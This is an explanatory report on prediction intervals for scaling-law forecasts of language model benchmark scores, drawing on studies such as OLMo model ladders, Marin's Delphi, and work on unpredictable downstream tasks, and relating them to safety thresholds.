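# Prediction intervals for scaling-law forecasts of AI task scores, and safety margins based on them

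## What a score forecast and its error bar are

A scaling-law forecast estimates how well a large AI model will perform once trained. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. The practice is most common with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their performance improves in a fairly regular way as developers use more computation for training, and the largest training runs cost too much to repeat.

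Such forecasts also matter for safety. Some rules set a threshold, a score or capability level at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or submit to review. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should share one measure of progress, based on how well their models predict text, to inform common safety standards. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* how this might work. Each laboratory would adopt limits based on that measure and others, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. A developer bound by such a limit needs to know in advance whether its next training run will cross it.

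Suppose a developer has five small training runs and must predict the test score of a run with 100 times the compute. A curve fitted to the small runs gives one number, say 69%. That number is of little use unless the developer also knows how far the actual score could be from it. An interval such as "55% to 80%" estimates that range.

### Compute, loss and the ladder

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on.

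Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Sebastian Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit of this scale, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. The model's loss is the average over all tokens, and lower is better. A task score, by contrast, is the accuracy or pass rate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions.

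A scaling ladder is a set of small models of increasing size, all trained with the same recipe. Developers use it to forecast the result of a much larger run, called the target run. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical ladder for the OLMo 2 language models. It has four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of data. The 16 runs took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, while the two target runs took 1.6 × 10²³ and 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

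Extrapolation distance is the target's compute divided by the largest compute in the fit. The largest run in that ladder used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the extrapolation distances for the two targets were roughly 80 and 200.

### From compute to loss to score

The usual scaling law for loss is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. A sets the size of the loss above the floor, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−α) (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). With α = 0.15, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above the floor.

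OpenAI used this form for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its engineers fitted the curve to runs with at most one ten-thousandth of the model's compute, then forecast its final loss on internal code shortly after the run began. The forecast was close. But it was a forecast of loss, and a task score needs a further curve, usually S-shaped:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

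The score from guessing is b, which is 0.25 on a test with four choices. The ceiling is b + a. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls past that point. As models get stronger, their loss falls and their accuracy rises from about b towards b + a. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that using this curve assumes that average loss contains all the information needed to predict the task score, and that the relationship is logistic (the S-shape above).

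A two-step forecast uses the loss predicted by the first curve as the input to the second. Suppose, with invented values, that the floor is 1.7 nats, α = 0.15, and the largest small run has a loss of 2.7. At 100 times the compute, the loss above the floor falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so the forecast loss is 2.2. An S-curve with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 2.3 and k = 5 converts that loss to an accuracy of 72%, compared with 34% for the largest small run. If the target's loss turned out to be 2.15 instead, the same curve would give 76%, so an error of 0.05 nats in the first step would shift the accuracy forecast by about four percentage points.

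Bhagia and colleagues changed the method slightly by forecasting loss from N and D as separate inputs, because a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time can use the same compute. They also measured loss only on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. Other researchers skip the loss forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, with an average error under 3 points at up to 6.7 times the compute used for the fit. Bhagia and colleagues tried a one-step forecast from N and D and missed by more than 30 points on average, but they used a different formula and extrapolated much further.

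In this report, forecast error means the actual score minus the forecast score, so it is positive when the model does better than expected. It matters which quantity the error refers to, because a run's score forecast can be good even when its loss forecast is less so. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a 7.4-billion-parameter run at eight times the fitted compute scored 0.387 on CORE, a composite benchmark, against a forecast of 0.384, an error of +0.003. The same run's loss on general text was 0.03 below its forecast.

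### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

The term "error bar" can refer to two different ranges. A confidence interval is a range for the fitted curve or one of its parameters. For the curve, it estimates where the average score would lie if the developer could train many models at the target size. A prediction interval is a range for the score of one new run, so it also includes that run's noise.

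A prediction interval can be much wider than the confidence interval at the same point. Penn State's online statistics lesson *SLR Estimation & Prediction* fits a line to skin cancer deaths by latitude. For locations at 40 degrees north, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate is 145 to 156 deaths per 10 million people. The 95% prediction interval for a single location is 111 to 189, seven times as wide. More data can shrink the confidence interval near the middle of the range almost to nothing, but the prediction interval stays wide because individual locations still differ from the average.

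A developer trains the target model once, so the relevant interval is the prediction interval, but published scaling work often gives a confidence interval. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, got a confidence interval by resampling their small runs 1,000 times, refitting the line each time, and taking the middle 95% of the lines. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, calculated their interval from the uncertainty in the curve's parameters alone, then compared it with the scores of single models. For CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, they forecast a score of 79.6% on the image test ImageNet, with an interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. The measured score was 79.2%, which is within the interval.

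Their table also has a row for MaMMUT, a rival design, at a model size and amount of data that the team used in an actual training run. The forecast was 82.0%, with an interval of 81.5% to 82.6%, but the trained model scored 80.3%, which is below the interval. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the forecasts assumed fresh data and the actual runs repeated theirs about nine times. Still, an interval about one point wide that doesn't account for variation between individual runs leaves very little room for such a difference.

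In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) draw plausible parameter values, then draw a new score from the scatter the model implies around the curve, and repeat. Including the second draw makes the result a prediction interval.

### The textbook formula, worked through

When the fitted curve is a straight line, the prediction interval has a simple formula:

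ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Sxx)

Here ŷ is the forecast, n is the number of small runs, and s is the typical distance of their results from the line. The multiplier t depends on the confidence level and on n. For a 95% interval, it is 3.18 with five runs and approaches 1.96 as n grows. Under the root, the 1 accounts for noise in the new run, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. In the last term, x* is the target's position, x̄ is the average position of the small runs, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Without the 1, the formula gives a confidence interval.

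The logit, log(p/(1−p)) for an accuracy p, turns an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100% into a straight line. In an invented example, five runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁸·⁵, 10¹⁹, 10¹⁹·⁵ and 10²⁰ FLOP score 16%, 23%, 27%, 31% and 41% on a test where guessing earns nothing. If x is the exponent, then x̄ = 19 and Sxx = 2.5. The fitted line rises by 0.60 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, and s is 0.088.

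| Target compute (FLOP) | Extrapolation distance | Forecast | Half-width in logits | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1× | 40% | 0.35 | 32% to 49% |
| 10²¹ | 10× | 55% | 0.47 | 43% to 66% |
| 10²² | 100× | 69% | 0.61 | 55% to 80% |
| 10²³ | 1,000× | 80% | 0.77 | 65% to 90% |

The half-width in logits more than doubles over three powers of ten. In percentage points, the interval stops widening at the end only because the S-curve flattens near its ceiling. At 100 times the compute, the three terms under the root are 1, 0.2 and 3.6. The third reflects uncertainty about the slope and contributes most of the width. The confidence interval at that point, 56% to 79%, is almost as wide as the prediction interval. A threshold at 75% would lie above the forecast but well inside the range of plausible scores. A safety rule therefore needs a margin, a distance below the threshold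 within which the developer treats a forecast as crossing it.

### What the formula takes for granted

All of this holds only if the line is the right curve. Suppose a quarter of the test's questions have wrong answer keys, so the true ceiling is 75%. An S-curve with that ceiling fits the five invented runs about as well as the original one, but it forecasts 61% instead of 69% at 100 times the compute, and 67% instead of 80% at 1,000 times. The developer could not tell from s that the original curve was wrong. Penn State's lesson restricts the formula to targets within the range of the data, and scaling forecasts are meant to go beyond that range.

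The errors must also be independent, equally spread and roughly normal (bell-shaped). Scaling data often don't meet these conditions. Bhagia and colleagues fitted their S-curves to about 1,400 points, but these were checkpoints (snapshots taken during training) from just 16 runs, and the team had averaged neighboring checkpoints to smooth out noise. Treating them as 1,400 separate experiments would make an interval far too narrow. The scatter also isn't constant. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* leaves out runs that score less than 5 points above guessing because their results vary more.

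Finally, the process that produced the small runs must stay the same at the larger scale, and a better training recipe changes it. Researchers sometimes correct for this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, but the size of the correction may change with scale. In the study that forecast CORE, the improved design needed 1.8 times less compute than the standard one at the size of its largest run, and the fitted curves project 2.7 times less at 10²⁵ FLOP. Trends over time can also change sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This trend is over calendar time rather than compute, so it doesn't refute any particular scaling law, but a textbook prediction interval around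 the earlier trend would have missed badly.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. An interval method is well calibrated if its coverage matches its label, so that 95% intervals contain the actual score about 95 times in 100. One success is weak evidence of good calibration, since an interval with a true coverage of 50% also succeeds half the time. Three misses in ten separate forecasts are stronger evidence of poor calibration, because well-calibrated 95% intervals would miss that often in only about one in a hundred sets of ten.

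A 95% prediction interval should contain the actual score 95% of the time at the compute range where the forecast will be used. Intervals that are too wide at twice the compute and too narrow at 100 times the compute can still average 95% coverage. Intervals also need to be narrow enough to be useful, since one from 0% to 100% always contains the score but gives no information about it. Methods that set the width from past forecast errors aim for both correct coverage and a useful width.

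Actual scores fall outside the stated range for four main reasons. Several curves may fit the small runs about equally well but diverge widely beyond the data. Benchmarks are noisy, especially short ones, which adds error to both the scores used in the fit and the score being forecast. On some tasks, accuracy stays near guessing across all the small runs and then rises sharply, so the small runs provide little evidence of when the rise will come. Developers also change things between the small runs and the released model, most obviously by adding reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect this later stage of training.

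## The case that task scores can be forecast closely

Developers can control some of these sources of error by keeping the training recipe the same at every model size, choosing a large benchmark, and forecasting accuracy through an intermediate measure that changes more smoothly. Optimists think a developer who does all this can predict a large model's scores closely from small runs. They attribute most bad forecasts to a changed recipe or a poorly chosen intermediate measure.

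Forecasters use an intermediate measure because accuracy can hide progress. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 5%, a larger model gives it 20%, and both give one wrong answer 30%. Both models get the question wrong, so accuracy does not change. But the loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 nats to 1.6, so forecasters can fit a curve to the loss and extrapolate it.

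### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

An early example is OpenAI's forecast of how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It appeared in the same 2023 report as the forecast of GPT-4's loss, and it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A larger model sometimes does worse on a particular problem, so the engineers averaged over many problems. They fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

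−mean(log pass rate) = A·C^(−α)

OpenAI left out the benchmark's 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the other five forecasts were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

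The formula makes some of this selection necessary. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so every model in the fit has to solve every included problem at least occasionally. That rules out problems the small models never solve, which are often the ones a safety team most wants to forecast. The average logarithm also differs from the pass rate, the score people usually quote. If a model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its pass rate is 50%, but its average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

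### Model ladders, step by step

Bhagia and colleagues wanted to forecast scores on individual tasks, using little compute, for target models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their small models used the same data mixture as the targets and the same kind of learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the size of each update as training proceeds). The 7B target had stopped partway through its schedule, so the team kept the recipe consistent by training it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate.

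The method starts with a task loss. For each question, the team measured how improbable the model found the text of the correct answer, per byte of text. They averaged this over the last five checkpoints of each small run, then fitted a separate curve for each task:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

On average, these curves matched the small runs to within 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on the task.

Next, the team fitted an S-curve to predict accuracy from task loss. The choice with the lowest loss counts as the model's answer. The team dropped the first 10% of each run because it was too noisy, and added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve reasonable on tasks that were hard for the small models.

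For both targets, the forecasts were within 2 points on four tasks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Social IQa (social situations). On the other four, the average error was about 7 points. Over all eight, it was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. The table gives errors as a percentage of the actual value.

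| Task | Task loss error, 7B | Accuracy error, 7B | Accuracy error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

This is good evidence that scores can be forecast closely on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. The same method worked at both extrapolation distances.

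The table also shows that a task can have a good loss forecast and a poor score forecast, or the reverse. For OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was off by only 1.3%, but the accuracy forecast was off by 10.6%. For CommonsenseQA, the loss error was larger and the accuracy error was smaller. For Social IQa, the S-curve missed the 7B model's accuracy by 4.7% when given the true loss, but by only 2.0% when given the forecast loss, because the errors in the S-curve and the loss forecast happened to partly cancel. There is no reason to expect that for the next model.

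On both ARC tests, which consist of school science questions, the target models scored higher than forecast. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a safety threshold, because a model could cross the threshold when it was forecast to stay below it.

Bhagia and colleagues looked for a warning sign that a developer could check before the target run. They measured how much each task's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest small model. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the S-curve's error on the 7B model. However, most of that correlation comes from one task, Winogrande, where the S-curve missed by 24%. Without Winogrande, the correlation is about 0.33, so the check may catch a very noisy task but does little to rank the others by forecast error.

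The team also used the same ladder to forecast task scores for a 32B model trained on 6 trillion tokens, at an extrapolation distance of nearly 600. The errors were larger, but the less noisy tasks were still easier to forecast.

### Delphi

In 2026, William Held and the Marin community, an open project that develops language models in public, released Delphi, a set of models they designed for this kind of forecasting. The models' training compute ranges from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. At each of the smaller budgets, the team trained models of several sizes to find which gave the lowest loss. It did 81 of these small runs, none much above 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

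Delphi supports the case mainly through its recipe, which chooses training settings by formula. The best settings change with scale, and a developer who retunes them by hand at each size is no longer following one recipe. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the optimizer keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value, which removes the need for weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights and normally needs tuning. The learning rate is lower for longer training runs. It is multiplied by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest model, which trained on 628 billion tokens, the factor is 0.19.

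Marin preregistered its forecast of that model's final loss, publishing it before the result existed. The model has 25 billion parameters and used 300 times as much compute as the runs behind the forecast. Its loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. According to *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026), Delphi has seven large runs outside the fit in all, but they cover only three compute budgets, so they test the curve at only three points. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) refits the same 81 runs to study how firmly the small runs determine the curve.

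Marin used a two-step method to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The first step fits a smooth measure to the Delphi models. This measure is the log-probability of the answer choices for MMLU and the loss on a written solution for HumanEval and GSM8K. The second step converts the measure to a score with an S-curve. The Delphi models score near chance on these tests below about 10²¹ FLOP, so their scores cannot determine the S-curve, and Marin fitted it to outside models, including Llama, Qwen and OLMo. According to Marin's model card for one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, scores near chance are expected at that size even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

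The 0.2% figure is for loss, and Marin's model cards give no matching figure for the three benchmarks. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check for GSM8K in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They measured the largest Delphi model at 25.9% and reran the two-step method. When they fitted both steps to the smaller Delphi models alone, the forecast was close to zero at every size and missed by 16 to 24 points. With outside models, the S-curve fitted well, but once they held out enough of the larger Delphi models, small errors in the forecast loss led to large errors in the score. Their own method came within 3 points using runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP. It mixes the small models' word predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution, which makes the test easier for the small models.

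A little algebra shows why the score was so sensitive. For an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100%, a small loss error ΔL changes the accuracy p by about:

Δp ≈ k · p(1 − p) · ΔL

The effect is largest at 50% accuracy and nearly disappears close to 0 or 100%. At 50%, an error of 0.02 nats shifts the score by 2.5 points with a moderate slope of k = 5, and by 10 points with k = 20. The largest Delphi model was on the steep part of the GSM8K curve. A developer worried about a new capability is likely to be in the same position, because that is where a model goes from rarely to usually succeeding.

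The outside models used to fix the S-curve must also be at least as good at the task as the target model will be. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that a developer training beyond the scale of any public base model has no such models to use. The method is therefore more useful to developers catching up with the frontier than to those advancing it.

### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

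Another group of optimists would drop the intermediate measure altogether. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For models with a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, they propose:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy after a correction for guessing, so that 0 means chance and 1 means every answer is right. The curve is S-shaped in log compute, like the two-step method's, but it has only two parameters to fit, A and α, which differ between benchmarks. In an invented example, a benchmark has α = 0.3 and a model has Q = 30%. Each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, so the forecast is 55% at ten times the compute and 74% at a hundred times.

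The team fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and compared its forecasts for larger runs with those of a two-step method. The direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while the two-step method missed by 4.7 when its second step used an S-curve and 4.4 when it used a straight line. The team attributes the difference to the second step amplifying the first step's error. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step S-curve fitted the small runs better than a more flexible direct formula but extrapolated worse. A close fit to small runs is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast.

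Bhagia and colleagues' one-step forecasts were far less accurate, but they extrapolated much further (distances of roughly 80 and 200, against at most 6.7 in the Apple study). The studies also differed in the ratio of training data to model size. The Apple team trained every model in its comparison on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute alone determined both model size and data. In the ladder study, the small models saw at most 200 tokens per parameter, while the 7B target saw more than 570, so the forecast had to extrapolate in that ratio as well as in compute. The Apple result is a good reason to prefer the direct law over short distances with a fixed ratio, but it provides little evidence about long distances.

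Even over short distances, the direct law's accuracy varied widely between tests, with an average error of 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K. When the team switched the training data to general web text, the law still fitted eight of the benchmarks, but scores on math and code stayed at chance. Krajewski and colleagues also found that each task has a minimum amount of compute below which the fits become unreliable. They report average errors and leave calibrated prediction intervals to future work.

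### Why averages are easier to forecast

Forecasting the average over many tasks is easier than forecasting any one of them. Samir Gadre and colleagues did this in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), using 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They related the average error rate over a set of tasks to perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L nats. Their formula is a power law:

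Err = ε − k·P^(−γ)

Here P is perplexity, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The law forecast the average error rate of two larger runs from experiments that used 1/20 of the compute. With the same set of models, loss could be forecast from experiments that used 1/300 of the compute, so even an average over tasks required a much shorter extrapolation than loss did.

Averaging helps because the errors on different tasks partly cancel. If each task's forecast error has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two tasks' errors is ρ, the error of the average over n tasks has a standard deviation of:

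σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecast errors on 17 tasks each have a standard deviation of 4 points and are uncorrelated, the error in the average score has a standard deviation of about 1 point. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 2.9 points, and adding more tasks barely reduces it. There is reason to think errors are often correlated, because a model that is better than expected will probably beat its forecast on most tasks at once.

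Li and Liu forecast ten benchmark scores for models of up to 1 billion parameters from the records of smaller models, using TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting values in tables. Their errors on single tasks ranged from 0.5 points on MMLU to 5.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, with a mean of 1.9. If these errors had been independent, the forecast of the ten-task average would have been off by about 0.6 points. It was off by 1.6 because most of the error was shared across tasks. For the 1B models, forecasts of the ten-task average were too low by a mean of 2.4 points.

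An average can also be the wrong thing to forecast. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) warns that aggregate test sets give clean trends but hide differences between the groups within them. Safety thresholds usually concern a particular capability, such as helping with a cyberattack, and a smooth average over 17 unrelated tasks does not show when a model will have that capability. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues later analyzed Gadre's tasks one at a time and found much less regular behavior.

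### What preregistration adds

A researcher who already knows the target's score can unintentionally make a forecast look more accurate than it is. The ladder study shows how large this effect can be. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced task loss with loss on general web text, the error on ARC-Challenge for the 7B model fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, while the error on HellaSwag rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. They published both sets of results and recommended task loss as the general rule. A less careful team could have picked the better measure for each task after seeing the scores and reported smaller errors than a real forecast would achieve.

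Preregistration prevents this because the forecaster has to choose the formula and the measure before knowing which will work. It also records failures, provided that the developer registers every large run and not just the ones it feels confident about. Marin has continued to preregister runs since Delphi. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 16 billion of 129 billion). The actual loss was lower. This is good for the developer, but it is still a forecast error, and with errors in this direction, a model could cross a threshold unexpectedly.

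Marin's next large run, the Hero Run, trains a model with about 535 billion parameters. Its official scaling law extrapolates from four smaller runs and gives no prediction interval. On 25 August 2026, Li and Liu saved that law's forecast alongside one of their own, which also used data from the first 3.84% of the run. Over the next 14 checkpoints, up to 14.61% of training, the official law missed by 0.058 nats on average and theirs by 0.022. Their advantage came from the early data, since without it their method missed by 0.079 nats, more than the official law did. A developer could revise a forecast this way during training, but not before deciding whether to start the run.

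Li and Liu also gave a 90% interval, and all 14 checkpoints fell inside it. They fixed their predictions in advance but settled the scoring rules only after the first two results arrived. A larger problem is that the 14 checkpoints come from one run. If the run is going better than expected, every checkpoint will be off in the same direction, so the 14 successes provide little more evidence than one would.

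If forecast intervals had a true coverage of only 80%, they would contain 14 independent results in a row about 4% of the time. Fourteen straight successes would therefore be fairly strong evidence that coverage is above 80%, while 13 would fall just short of the usual 5% standard. To get that evidence for large models, a developer would need 14 separate training runs, each with an interval for the score itself registered in advance.

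## The case that task forecasts fail too often to trust

Skeptics think the close forecasts described above come mostly from tasks where accuracy happens to scale predictably. They argue that on many other tasks, accuracy follows no stable curve as models grow. A prediction interval around a fitted curve is misleading when the curve stops applying.

Suppose five small models, at the same compute levels as in the earlier example, score 25.2%, 24.9%, 25.3%, 24.8% and 25.1% on a test with four choices per question. All five are guessing. A straight line fits the scores closely, and the textbook formula gives a 95% prediction interval of 23.3% to 26.5% at 100 times the compute. But if the target model has learned the task, it might score 60%. The interval is narrow only because none of the small models can do the task, so their scores are all close to 25%.

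### Six patterns in 46 tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to find out how common such problems are. They went back to the 46 tasks in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, the study by Gadre and colleagues that forecast an average over tasks. For each task, they plotted accuracy against loss and looked for a relationship of this form:

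f(y) = a·g(x) + b

Here x is the loss, y is the score, and f and g are simple transformations that turn the curve into a straight line. Gadre's power law has this form because the error rate is a linear function of P^(−γ).

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 fell into five irregular patterns. The team sorted the tasks by eye so that the result would not depend on one formula. The scores in the table are invented and are listed from the model with the highest loss to the model with the lowest.

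| Pattern | What happens as loss falls | Invented scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Accuracy rises with little scatter | 30, 36, 41, 47, 52 |
| Inverse | Accuracy falls | 48, 45, 41, 38, 34 |
| Nonmonotonic | Accuracy switches between rising and falling | 30, 38, 44, 39, 33 |
| Noisy | Accuracy rises, but with a lot of scatter | 30, 44, 33, 53, 45 |
| Trendless | Accuracy is flat, or too noisy to show a trend | 26, 24, 27, 25, 24 |
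| Breakthrough | Accuracy is flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | 25, 25, 26, 61, 64 |

CommonsenseQA, one of the tasks in the ladder study, is a real example of the nonmonotonic pattern.

Some of these patterns are worse for a forecaster than others. On a noisy task, a point forecast will often miss, but a wide interval can still have the right coverage. The nonmonotonic and breakthrough patterns are worse because the small runs may give no sign that the trend is about to change. In the nonmonotonic row, a developer who had seen only the first three scores would forecast something above 44%. An inverse trend can also mislead, since accuracy on some tasks falls for a while and then rises again in larger models. A developer who extrapolated the fall to check a safety threshold would then underestimate the larger model's score.

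### Changing the validation text or the test format

The loss in these curves depends on the validation text, the unseen text researchers use to measure it. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. Lourie and colleagues compared the two groups using two validation texts, C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

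On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve of score against loss when the team measured loss on C4. When it measured loss on code, the curves separated, and the models trained on C4 scored much better even when their loss was worse. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, the models trained on RedPajama looked better when the team measured loss on C4, but those trained on C4 looked better when it measured loss on code.

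Each comparison used the same models and test scores and changed only the horizontal axis. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes a lot of source code and C4 very little, so training on RedPajama lowers the loss on code without improving every other skill as much.

In a follow-up study, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar capabilities if they are trained on the same data, even if their architectures differ. They warn that this correspondence breaks when the data change. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. A developer making a two-step forecast therefore can't assume that the same loss will still correspond to the same score if the training data change between the small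 runs and the target.

The 2025 study then checked whether trends survive a change of experimental setup. It compared Gadre's results with those of a second project, which Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *DataDecide*. The two projects shared ten tasks and some of the same training data, but they differed in model architecture, prompts and test format. The trend looked different on three of the tasks:

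- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices.
- MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter were very different.
- BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide's results. Those models covered only a narrow range of loss, and a trend did appear over the wider range of Gadre's models.

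The comparison can't show which difference changed the CommonsenseQA trend, because many details differed at once. It does show that whether CommonsenseQA is predictable depends on the version of the test and on the models. The BoolQ result also suggests that some tasks with no apparent trend would look regular if researchers tested a wider range of models.

### Why accuracy is harder to forecast than probability

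These comparisons show that trends vary but don't explain why. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues offer an explanation for multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the right answer and to particular wrong answers, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are much harder to forecast.

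They follow the calculation of a score through four steps. It starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could write next. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability, p(right). The third step divides by the total probability of the available choices:

p_choices(right) = p(right) / Σ p(choice i)

In the last step, the model gets the question right if it gives the correct answer the highest probability of the choices, and wrong otherwise.

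Here is an invented case, with one four-choice question and four models of increasing size.

| Compute (FLOP) | Log-probability of right answer | p(right) | Strongest wrong answer | Other two wrong answers, total | p_choices(right) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | −3.00 | 5% | 4% | 3% | 42% | Right |
| 10²¹ | −2.30 | 10% | 15% | 5% | 33% | Wrong |
| 10²² | −1.61 | 20% | 12% | 8% | 50% | Right |
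| 10²³ | −0.92 | 40% | 45% | 5% | 44% | Wrong |

The log-probability rises by 0.69 with every tenfold increase in compute, so a forecaster could extend it perfectly, but the result still alternates between right and wrong. Rank correlation, which is 1 when every larger model has a higher value, is 1 for the first two measures, 0.6 for p_choices and −0.45 for the result. The largest model assigns 40% probability to the right answer but gets the question wrong because it assigns 45% to one wrong answer. If the remaining 60% were spread evenly over the three wrong answers, each would have 20% and the model would get the question right.

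Schaeffer and colleagues measured these correlations question by question across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the right answer. Converting the log-probability to a probability leaves rank correlations unchanged, but normalizing it over the available answer choices reduced that share to about 40%, and converting to accuracy reduced it further. The same ordering held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

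The team also tested the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each choice's probability and its correct value (1 for the right answer and 0 for the others). The Brier score is smoother than accuracy, but it didn't recover the correlation that the division had removed. Smoothness isn't enough if the measure still depends on wrong answers that the forecaster hasn't modeled.

This may help explain why the ladder study, whose task loss ignored wrong answers, forecast the loss on OpenBookQA well but the accuracy poorly.

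Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over a whole benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy isn't a linear function of the probabilities. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another can change the result or leave it alone, depending on whether either one's probability was close to the right answer's. The average probability of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how many questions a model will get right.

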